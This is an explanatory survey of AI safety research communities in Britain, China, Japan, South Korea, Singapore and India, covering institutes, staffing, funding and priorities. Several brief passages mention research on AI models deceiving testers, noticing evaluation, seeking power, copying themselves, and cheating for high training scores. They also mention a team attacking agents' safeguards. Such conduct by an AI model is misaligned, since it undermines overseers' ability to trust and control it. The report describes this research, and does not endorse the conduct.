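Foreign researchers face further limits. The director's post was open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to many Europeans already settled in Britain, but the advert did not list Americans. Technical posts may be more open, since an American, Xander Davies, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that vetting rules may prevent experts who join without having lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.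 It also reports that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff.

The AI Security Institute planned to open a San Francisco office in summer 2024, when its London team had 30 people, partly to recruit staff. CoStar News's *British Government's AI Safety Branch Plans First US Hub in San Francisco* (2024) quotes two other reasons: to work with the large labs based in London and San Francisco, and to strengthen ties with the United States. London remains the institute's main base. At least seven of the eight jobs it advertised in October 2026 were there.

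The institute needs good relations with the labs because it has no legal power to make them share their models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. But in September the White House asked the labs to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. A decision in Washington can therefore halt much of the work of a hub that depends on testing American models.

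### What each city does now

Nearly all of the technical work is in London. The AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have their headquarters there.

Many newcomers start at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office near Old Street. It opened in September 2023 and is similar to Constellation in Berkeley, but smaller. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists Apollo, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and Leap Labs, a small research company, among LISA's first tenants. LISA has also hosted independent researchers and people whose employers are elsewhere.

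Several training programmes have used the LISA office. ARENA teaches machine learning engineering for safety work in four to five weeks. LASR and Pivotal help newcomers complete a research project over a few months, and MATS has run an extension of its fellowship at LISA. Someone can therefore take a short course, begin a research project and meet possible employers in the same building.

LISA also shows how closely the two hubs are connected. Ryan Kidd of MATS, which is headquartered in the Bay Area, was on LISA's founding team. Open Philanthropy first supported LISA in November 2023. It then gave £563,600, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI General Support*, and another £1,268,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI*.

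Oxford still has a strong group of researchers working on strategy and governance. Forethought, a small non-profit, studies how society could handle a rapid transition to very capable AI, and the university's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works on policy questions such as how countries could verify an agreement. Cambridge has its two centres, a few small technical groups, and the ERA fellowship, which brings new researchers to the city for about two months.

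Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe GovAI, Apollo and the company Faculty AI as part of an "organic ecosystem" that emerged around the AI Security Institute and the Bletchley summit. They say this ecosystem created 12,500 jobs, but most of these must be in the wider industry that checks AI products for customers, since GovAI has about 40 people and Apollo about 20. GovAI is also five years older than the institute, so the state joined an existing community at least as much as it created one.

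### American labs in London

In 2026 American companies began to expand quickly in London. AI firms leased 565,000 square feet of offices there in the first four months of the year, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). Most of this space is for engineering and sales, but some will house safety researchers.

Anthropic has taken a London office with room for about 800 people. In April it had more than 200 employees in the city, including around 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). The figure of 60 comes from a LinkedIn post by Pip White, an Anthropic executive, and it is not known who was counted as a safety researcher. If the figure is roughly right, Anthropic has more safety researchers in London than McAleese counted in the whole company.

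This makes London look considerably larger than it does in a count by headquarters. The institute's 100 technical staff, Anthropic's 60 researchers, and McAleese's figures of 30 for Google DeepMind and 19 for Apollo add up to about 210, over twice the 99 in that count. These figures come from different dates and use different definitions, and a looser definition would also raise the count for the Bay Area's labs. But the gap in technical staff between the two hubs is probably smaller than the count by headquarters shows.

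OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London, where it then had only about 30 researchers, would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Its research chief, Mark Chen, promised that the London staff would be responsible for "key components" of its most advanced research, including work on safe model development. The company has since secured an office for 544 people, due to open in 2027, and has about 200 London employees in all, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

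Chen credited Britain's talent and leading universities for OpenAI's choice of London, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026). Politics may have contributed to Anthropic's expansion there. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reported that British officials courted the company after its tensions with the American government.

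The expansion will give safety researchers in London more jobs to choose from, but it will also make hiring harder for small employers. Constantin reports that the American companies are already driving up pay for the people British start-ups want to hire. The AI Security Institute and the non-profits recruit some of the same engineers and have less money to offer them.

### Where effective altruists live

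London had the most respondents of any city in the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, with 6.7%, just ahead of the Bay Area with 5.7%. London's share has stayed fairly high over the years, while the Bay Area's has been lower in recent surveys.

This doesn't show that people left California. If 60 of 1,000 respondents live in the Bay Area one year and 60 of 1,200 a few years later, the Bay Area's share falls from 6% to 5%. Local organisers can also raise a city's share by urging members to reply. London and the Bay Area differ by only one percentage point, which an energetic organiser might reverse.

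The survey also sampled the effective altruism movement rather than AI safety researchers specifically. Many respondents work on global poverty or animal welfare, and many safety researchers have no connection with the movement. The survey can show that London is a major centre for a community from which safety organisations recruit, but not that it has more safety researchers than the Bay Area. The staff estimates suggest that the Bay Area has more.

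About half of the survey's respondents in Britain live in London, while only a sixth of those in the United States live in the Bay Area. In Britain, 34% of respondents come from another country, compared with 12% in the United States. Respondents in Oxford remain unusually committed, with 72% placing themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 49% in London.

### Whether British researchers have different priorities

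*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* claims that the British and Bay Area communities have different priorities. McAleese's list, which gives each organisation one main type of research, allows a rough test of this claim. Among the larger technical organisations, those that mainly evaluate models have 70% of the FTEs in Britain and 15% in the Bay Area. Those labelled as interpretability groups have none of the FTEs in Britain and 41% in the Bay Area.

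The labels exaggerate the difference. The list puts all of Anthropic under interpretability, although the company also tests its models and trains them to behave well. It puts Google DeepMind in a miscellaneous category despite its well-known interpretability research. The AI Security Institute also has a large effect on the British figure, since without it evaluation groups would have 39% of the British FTEs.

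The institute's published work overlaps heavily with research in California. It measures how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, as METR does in Berkeley. In 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. It also studies how to control a model that can't be trusted, which is Redwood Research's speciality, and whether models notice they are being tested, which also concerns the labs.

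Some of its research topics reflect its place in government. It works with the security agencies on chemical and biological weapons, and it has studied whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. It keeps much of its research private, so its publications may understate how much national security work it does. Britain also has far more governance researchers than the Bay Area.

The Effective Altruism Survey offers slight evidence that British and American respondents differ in their beliefs. The British rated AI risk somewhat higher, but both groups ranked the main causes in a similar order. On a combined measure of how strongly people favour work on catastrophic risks over global health, the two groups differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation, so their answers overlapped almost completely.

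The two hubs therefore differ mainly in who employs their researchers. A government that can't train a frontier model has good reason to test models built by others, while a company can more easily study the inner workings of its own. Leading figures at the institute have come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its vice-chair in September 2026, once led OpenAI's governance team. Comparing the projects that independent researchers at LISA and Constellation choose when no employer sets the topic would better test whether the hubs differ in outlook.

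## China

Most Chinese research groups that publish on AI safety belong to universities. The rest are mainly in companies and state-backed laboratories, and China has very few independent non-profits like those in Berkeley and London. Its commercial safety firms make much of their money by helping other companies meet government rules.

Most English-language figures on these groups come from Concordia AI, which Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes as an independent organisation in Beijing. Concordia publishes regular reports and a newsletter on Chinese safety research. It also tests models and holds conferences, so it is part of the field it counts and benefits when foreigners take that field seriously. But it also publishes unflattering results. Its public risk monitor scores 47 leading models, and according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes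 to China*, the Chinese ones do worse on safety than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### One word for safety and security

English-speaking researchers usually distinguish AI safety from AI security, which means protecting the systems from attack and theft. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. A translator has to choose one English word or write "Safety/Security", as the newsletter ChinAI does in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

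This can make the Chinese field look far too large. BotSmart, a Chinese company that sells safety services, put the country's "AI safety market" at more than 89 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2024 and forecast 242 billion by 2028. Research on misaligned models can account for only a tiny part of that, and the rest is presumably cybersecurity and content filtering. Nick Corvino quotes the forecast in ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (2026) and doubts it. The figures are also inconsistent, since they imply growth of 28% a year but BotSmart gives 22.3%.

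The same ambiguity can also cause a search to miss people. Anyone who searched only for the English word "safety" would miss the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which Concordia counts among the country's main safety groups.

In official use, *anquan* also includes control over what a model may say. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. According to ChinaTalk, the company must submit a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. It must also show that the model answers sensitive questions acceptably. A chatbot that calls Taiwan an independent country, or explains what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, would fail this requirement.

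Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and few people in Berkeley would call everything it covers AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, so a better translation would not remove the mismatch. Anyone counting Chinese safety researchers therefore has to state which kinds of *anquan* they include.

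### Concordia's counts

Concordia deals with the ambiguity by using a narrow definition. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, covers papers and preprints on frontier AI with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. Concordia defines frontier AI as highly capable general models and specialised models in dangerous areas such as bioengineering. The report excludes data security, the protection of model weights from theft, and autonomous weapons, but includes topics that belong to both safety and security, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks.

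This definition excludes many safety papers on smaller models, as Concordia acknowledges. ETO, using a much broader definition, counted an average of 94 Chinese articles a month from 2019 to 2024. Concordia counted nearly 15 a month in the six months before its 2024 report.

To find the main research groups, Concordia looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the work. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among these authors on three or more of the papers. The later figures in the table come from Concordia's July 2026 report, as described in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

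| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure | Key groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | Average | 13 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month | 28 |

Output has clearly grown, but "from 15 to 57" compares a six-month average with a single month. Researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, so one month can be unusually busy. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the latest rise. If papers appeared at random, averaging 36 a month, about 19 months in 20 would have between 24 and 48.

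The meaning of "frontier" matters more. In 2024 Concordia placed GPT-3 below the frontier and GPT-3.5 above it. If Concordia kept that line, almost any language model a researcher would use in 2026 is above it, so someone who tested small models for robustness in 2023 and now runs the same tests on a large one would enter the count without changing subject. If Concordia raised the line as models improved, the growth is more impressive than it looks. The counts are comparable only if Concordia also kept its other rules, such as how much of a paper Chinese authors must have contributed.

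Some of the growth is also worldwide. Safety's share of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026.

The number of key groups depends even more on the counting rules. It fell from 13 to 11 between October 2023 and May 2024, although monthly output more than doubled, because Concordia had set a much higher threshold. Concordia dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. A threshold of three papers also becomes easier to meet as each group publishes more, so the rise to 28 doesn't mean that 17 new teams have formed.

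It is not always clear which groups count as Chinese. Concordia's 2024 list includes a team from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but its map of the groups omits ByteDance because researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. The list also includes Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China.

### Universities and laboratories

Universities account for 20 of the 28 groups on the 2026 list (71%), but only 15 of the 67 organisations on McAleese's technical list (22%). Much of this difference comes from the methods, since Concordia started from papers and McAleese from organisations. Concordia's method would make the Western field look more academic too. The difference is clearer outside the universities, where the 2024 list has companies and state-backed laboratories instead of the charities common in Berkeley.

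Most of the 2024 groups were in Beijing and Shanghai. Tsinghua University and Peking University, both in Beijing, each had at least two, as did Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Fudan University, also in Shanghai, had one. Eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author with a best-paper award or nomination from a top conference, or a place among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their subfield. Concordia treats these honours as a sign that the safety work will be good, but many were probably for earlier work on other subjects.

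The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest contributor that Concordia has singled out. It co-authored about one in ten papers in the 2026 report. Its staff have built several tests for language models, including one with questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

Beijing is home to Concordia and several official or semi-official bodies. The Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly through China in early 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs one of the country's best-known safety tests.

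Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in France in February 2025, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name, roughly "China AI development and safety research network", describes it better, because it links existing institutions, whereas Britain's institute is a single government body. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, credit it with bringing together leading experts but think it will have trouble turning its ambition into influence.

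### Standards bodies and companies

TC260, the country's main standards committee for AI safety, may have more practical power than the association. In March 2026 it set up a working group solely for AI safety, a subject it had previously handled alongside others such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. According to AI Safety in China, its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. A Western committee on AI safety would be unlikely to have so many members from policing and cybersecurity, but they are natural choices here because *anquan* means both safety and security.

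At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work to anticipate frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results. TC260's priorities for 2026 include safety guardrails and the safety of AI agents, but also data security and personal information protection.

Chinese AI companies publish little about their safety work. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), and only nine models had results by launch day. The companies may have run tests in private, and many of the 857 releases were probably minor versions that no developer would document in full. But because the companies publish so little, it is impossible to judge from public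 records how many safety researchers they employ.

Companies appear to be doing more safety work. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on the Kimi model's hacking ability, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from earning high scores in training by cheating.

### Who pays

It is much harder in China than in Berkeley for a researcher to leave a university or company and live on a foundation grant. In a second essay, from October 2026 and cited by EconoTimes, Corvino argues that limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time jobs leave independent safety researchers with few options, and describes their funding as "basically no money".

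No published figure confirms or refutes this. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion (about $2 billion) went to scientific research. If 1% of the research money had gone to AI safety, the field would have received about $20 million, enough to support many independent groups. If Corvino is right, the share was far smaller, but the donation statistics don't list AI safety separately.

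Foreign foundations can't easily fill the gap. Under China's law on overseas non-profits, a foreign organisation may run or fund activities in the country only if it registers an office there or works through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino argues that these rules favour researchers inside established institutions, which would help explain why universities dominate Concordia's list.

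Commercial firms have a steadier source of income because the government requires safety checks. More than 6,000 filings have gone through the Cyberspace Administration's system. Corvino posed as a student start-up and online vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing. Many local governments offer subsidies only to companies that have completed a filing.

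Larger firms sell safety testing as well as paperwork. RealAI offers to test how well models withstand attacks, and publishes research on interpretability and loss of control. Zhipu AI, a leading developer, has used the internet company NetEase to check a model for dangerous capabilities before release. But RealAI would not tell Corvino how many customers it has, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for deeper tests until regulators require them.

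### What Chinese researchers study

Alignment was the most common topic in Concordia's 2024 collection, which also included strong work on robustness. Most of these papers would fit easily into a Western conference. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University worked on how a weaker model can help correct a stronger one. Researchers at Tianjin University built a test for signs of self-awareness and power-seeking in language models. A Tsinghua team used a group of cooperating chatbots to attack the safeguards of other AI agents.

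The main gap was in interpretability, which is a speciality of the Bay Area's larger organisations but made up only a small part of the Chinese collection. This was partly because Concordia excluded work on smaller models, the subject of many Chinese interpretability papers. The gap may have narrowed since. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of AI Safety in China, includes mechanistic interpretability among the subjects of recent Chinese papers. An earlier issue described papers on making protein models safe and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

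Some topics are more distinctively Chinese. One of Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests combines the usual checks for harmful answers with questions about Chinese values such as harmony. The Tianjin group has studied whether a model that learns human values in one language keeps them in another, which researchers who work only in English can easily overlook.

Beliefs about the future may also affect what people choose to study, since those who think superhuman AI is a long way off have less reason to work on controlling it now. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect human-level AI but have not internalized the idea of far more capable systems. Zhang Yaqin, a prominent professor at Tsinghua, said in December 2025 that truly autonomous general AI would take another 15 to 20 years. Zhang nevertheless warned that the risks from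 AI deception and from chemical and biological misuse were growing.

### Contact with Western researchers

Concordia visited OpenAI as part of a longer American trip. Maxwell, citing a Politico report, says the delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. Its members discussed Chinese research and whether countries could jointly slow the development of very powerful systems. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. The fact that they still had to ask such basic questions suggests the two communities have little routine contact.

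Much of the existing contact goes through a few people and events. Ng is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, alongside researchers from Berkeley, Oxford and Apollo Research. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. In early 2026 Concordia, Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Munich on how to handle a crisis caused by advanced AI. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reported that senior Chinese and foreign scientists met in Shanghai in 2025 and signed a statement calling for limits that AI must not cross.

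Staff from Chinese and American companies, including Baidu, Tencent, OpenAI and Anthropic, also wrote or reviewed two standards for testing AI systems, which an international body published in 2024. Employees of China's Ant Group wrote most of the standard on language models.

Official relations have been less steady. The two governments held talks on AI in May 2024, then had no direct contact on AI safety for two years. In May 2026 they agreed to resume talks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. At a summit that September they agreed on regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither side promised to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that when American AI leaders called for a slowdown that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

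Suspicion in both China and the United States makes meetings harder to arrange. In July 2026 Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The advisers arrived just as the United States was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. In Washington, two Republican lawmakers have opened an investigation into American companies that use Chinese AI, and American visa rules keep some Chinese researchers out of jobs and fellowships.

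Some researchers also distrust American AI companies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Western researchers who think it is dangerous to release powerful models openly would have to persuade people like Liu, who see open release as protection against a monopoly.

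Western arguments about AI safety reach Chinese readers, though often in edited form. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that a major financial news provider had translated nearly all of an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another outlet removed everything about China from the timeline of *AI 2027*, an American forecast of how AI might develop.

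### How far the state sets the priorities

On one reading of this evidence, China has a growing research community with much the same worries as its Western counterpart. Both the number of papers and their topics support this reading. In 2024 the hosts of the Carnegie Council podcast already thought that Chinese safety work was much more advanced than most foreigners realised.

The other reading is that the state largely decides what counts as safety, and that misaligned models and biological weapons are not among its main concerns. ChinaTalk argues that much of what passes for safety in China is compliance with ideological rules, and that regulators have rarely pressed companies about either risk. The official tests fit this description. In 2025 CAICT published results only for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. A state-led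 benchmark announced in July 2026 covers hallucinations and data leaks (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

The timing is evidence against the strongest version of this second reading. The Tianjin researchers were testing models for power-seeking by spring 2024. CAICT did not add deception and loss of control to its benchmark until February 2026, and the tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. On these topics, at least, university researchers were ahead of the official testers, perhaps following Western papers or their own judgement.

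The second reading fits paid work much better. A safety firm sells what regulators require, and a standards committee writes what its parent bodies ask for. An academic can study deception without a customer. But a company that wants to specialise in testing for it needs the government to require the tests or a donor to pay for them, and China has few such donors.

Official priorities are now moving towards the researchers' concerns. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the article did not call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. If the government starts to fund work on such risks, paper counts will probably rise further but become a poorer guide to what researchers would choose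 to study. Work on topics the government does not want to promote, such as how a ruling party could use AI to entrench its power, would then be a better test of researchers' independence.

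## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India each have a government-backed AI safety institute, but none has a frontier lab on the scale of OpenAI or Google DeepMind to hire safety researchers. *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $0.93 billion in Japan, $1.16 billion in India and $1.33 billion in South Korea, compared with $109 billion in the United States.

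The table gives the basic facts about the four institutes. A dash stands for an unknown headcount.

| Country | Institute | Start | Where it sits | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | February 2024 | Government technology agency | 31 in April 2026 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | – |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | State research centre | 8 at launch, about 30 planned |
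| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Network of partner institutions | – |

### Japan's institute

J-AISI has a small staff. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part in it, according to J-AISI (2026), and its secretariat is part of IPA, a government agency for information technology. J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

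The 31 staff include people who also hold posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent is lower. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. A draft national plan that month called for staff numbers to double immediately, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The roadmap in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) falls short of the prime minister's goal, with 60 staff planned within about a year and 100 within three.

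J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. It received 380 million yen (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, and the government set aside 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) to strengthen it in the next supplementary budget. The larger sum is about $1.8 million for each of its 31 staff, roughly four times what Britain's institute has per person. But some of the money will go to outside researchers, for example to study the safety of robots that work alongside people, and a supplementary budget doesn't guarantee the same sum the following year.

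The Cabinet Office found that by April 2026 J-AISI had mainly written guides for companies, because it lacked the people and facilities to build its own tests or evaluate models. Japan's National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese language models, which J-AISI distributed abroad under its own name. The electronics company NEC and others built an automatic testing tool for J-AISI under contract. J-AISI did not check models for hidden backdoors or attempts to steer users' opinions.

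Ministries were arranging to lend J-AISI 13 officials for a year or two. Five would work mainly on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three on administration. None of the 13 posts is clearly a research job, although the institute is also hiring researchers directly.

Much of the state's technical work therefore happens at the partner institutes. J-AISI (2025) lists their projects, including a large experiment in which people judge the safety of model answers, a method for checking those answers against the web, and safety tests for particular fields. Most of this work fits the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition of AI safety.

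### The independent groups in Tokyo

People interested in AI safety began to meet in Japan in 2018, six years before the government founded J-AISI. AI Safety Tokyo, which started in January 2023, runs seminars on recent research for academics, students and professionals. The AI Alignment Network, a non-profit that grew out of a 2023 conference, tries to interest Japanese researchers and officials in AI safety.

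Esa Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* (2026) estimates that all the AI safety groups outside J-AISI together pay for the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The largest, Shiba AI Lab, has around 35 researchers and has presented work at ICML and ICLR with almost no budget. About 25 other people do technical research independently. Koskinen directs AI Safety Tokyo as a volunteer and wants donors to fund these groups, but published the spreadsheet behind the estimates so that others could correct them.

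Japan therefore has about 60 independent researchers by headcount, but only 2.5 by number of salaries. If each of the 60 worked five hours a week, together they would do as much as seven or eight full-time staff. The headcount makes the community look as large as a big research organisation, but the salary count leaves out this part-time work.

Koskinen thinks another $2.1 million would raise the number of paid FTEs to 44 in 2027. That is about $51,000 per additional FTE, less than the $60,000 Koskinen gives as the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan, so the plan needs some cheaper staff or people hired for only part of the year. Even $60,000 is much less than the $105,000 to $140,000 Koskinen estimates for an entry-level post in the United States.

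Funding is hard to get. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only small ones for venue fees succeeded. A grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours of work, and visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people from accepting one. J-AISI has no grant programme, and Koskinen says the government's other research funding suits companies and consortia better than non-profits.

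These difficulties may be why the Technical AI Safety Conference left Tokyo. AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, a company with staff in the city, held the first one there in April 2024, with 105 people attending in person. The page for *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, a one-day event in Tokyo, lists 169 attendees. In May 2026 the conference moved to Oxford, where Noeon organised it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The page for *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* lists eight confirmed speakers, none with a Japanese affiliation. Koskinen blames the move on the lack of a funded community in Tokyo, though Oxford's many safety researchers would have been an attraction anyway.

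The conference had never drawn a mainly Japanese audience. When the organisers surveyed attendees after the 2024 event, only about a fifth of respondents were native Japanese speakers. The talks were in English because interpretation cost too much, and this probably kept some local researchers away.

### South Korea

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as part of the state-run Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI lent it eight people at first. The plan was to reach 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper reported concern that this was too few for both safety work and international cooperation.

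Kim Myung-joo, the institute's first director, came from the information security department of Seoul Women's University and specialises in AI ethics and reliability. Kim promised the institute would not act as a regulator and would help Korean companies sell abroad. Its recruitment page, *AISI Career*, describes a wider role that includes experiments on AI safety and research to predict new risks.

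Universities and companies joined a consortium around the institute. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists the heads of an AI institute at KAIST, a leading science university, and of a centre for reliable AI at Seoul National University among the guests at the institute's launch. The telecoms company KT sent its chief technology officer. Korean universities therefore had people working on reliability before the institute opened, but the guest list doesn't show how many of them study the risks of very capable models.

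ETRI also led the writing of an international standard on how to test AI systems. The work took more than five years, so it began well before the government created the institute. A common standard could save a Korean manufacturer from having to prove separately in every export market that its product is reliable, which fits Kim's promise to companies.

South Korea has gone further than Japan in regulating AI. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the safety institute a legal basis. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The act also sets duties for AI in sensitive uses such as healthcare and hiring, and requires AI-generated content to be labelled.

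The act gives companies a reason to pay for safety work, as filing rules do in China. But its computing threshold is so high that probably only a few developers, most of them foreign, meet it, and the government promised at least a year without fines. The duties on sensitive uses will affect many more Korean companies, so the act is likely to create more jobs in compliance and product testing than in research on misaligned models.

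### Singapore

Singapore's media and communications authority designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) as the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre began in October 2022 with S$50 million from the authority and the country's National Research Foundation. It also works on subjects such as digital identity, so only part of that money has paid for AI safety.

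The Digital Trust Centre named four initial areas for the institute: testing and evaluation, safe model design and deployment, content assurance (which includes ways to tell whether AI made an image or text), and governance. Because the institute is based at a university, its staff can do academic research more easily than officials in J-AISI's secretariat can. Outside government, the Singapore AI Safety Hub brings together people who want to enter the field.

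Singapore's government is also funding AI research more generally. The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026) reports a plan worth about $800 million, with scholarships for students and visiting professorships for leading foreign researchers. Safety is only one possible use of this money, but the plan could give the institute more people to recruit from.

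Singapore's best-known contribution to the field is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025. It came out of a meeting held alongside ICLR in Singapore that April. Singapore invited more than 100 people from 11 countries, including academics from the United States and China and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The document divides technical safety research into three parts. Risk assessment covers measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers specifying what people want from a system, building it accordingly and checking that it complies. Control covers what happens after release, such as monitoring a system and stopping it when something goes wrong. The three are meant to back each other up, so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm.

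The consensus also explains why rivals might work together on some of these problems. Aircraft makers compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash harms confidence in the whole industry. Similarly, AI companies and governments could share methods for measuring dangerous abilities without revealing how to build a better model.

Most of these topics would be familiar to a researcher in Berkeley. The agreement is valuable mainly because of who took part, while the American and Chinese governments had no direct talks on AI safety. But the participants came by invitation and spoke as researchers, and the document doesn't commit any government to fund any of the topics.

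### India

India's AI safety institute is a network made up of a central hub and partner research institutions and companies. The government announced it in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. In its call for partners, IndiaAI says that each partner will set up a "cell" and do the work the hub assigns to it. A headcount would therefore have to include university staff who spend only part of their time on the institute's work.

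The design could spread work across a large country and use researchers who would not move to Delhi. It could also leave the institute without a core team like Britain's, which can test a new model at short notice.

Its official priorities are local. According to the founding announcement, published by the government's digital agency, NeGD (2025), its research will be based on Indian datasets and on the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Tamil, and an English-language test for racial bias is unlikely to detect caste prejudice.

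The IndiaAI Mission has funded two rounds of safety projects. In the first, it chose eight from more than 2,000 proposals, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects eight projects to enhance ethical AI development*. In the second, it chose five from more than 400, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). Overall, it funded about 1 proposal in 200. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak or only loosely connected with safety, but given how many there were, a lack of funding seems to limit the field in India more than a lack of interest does.

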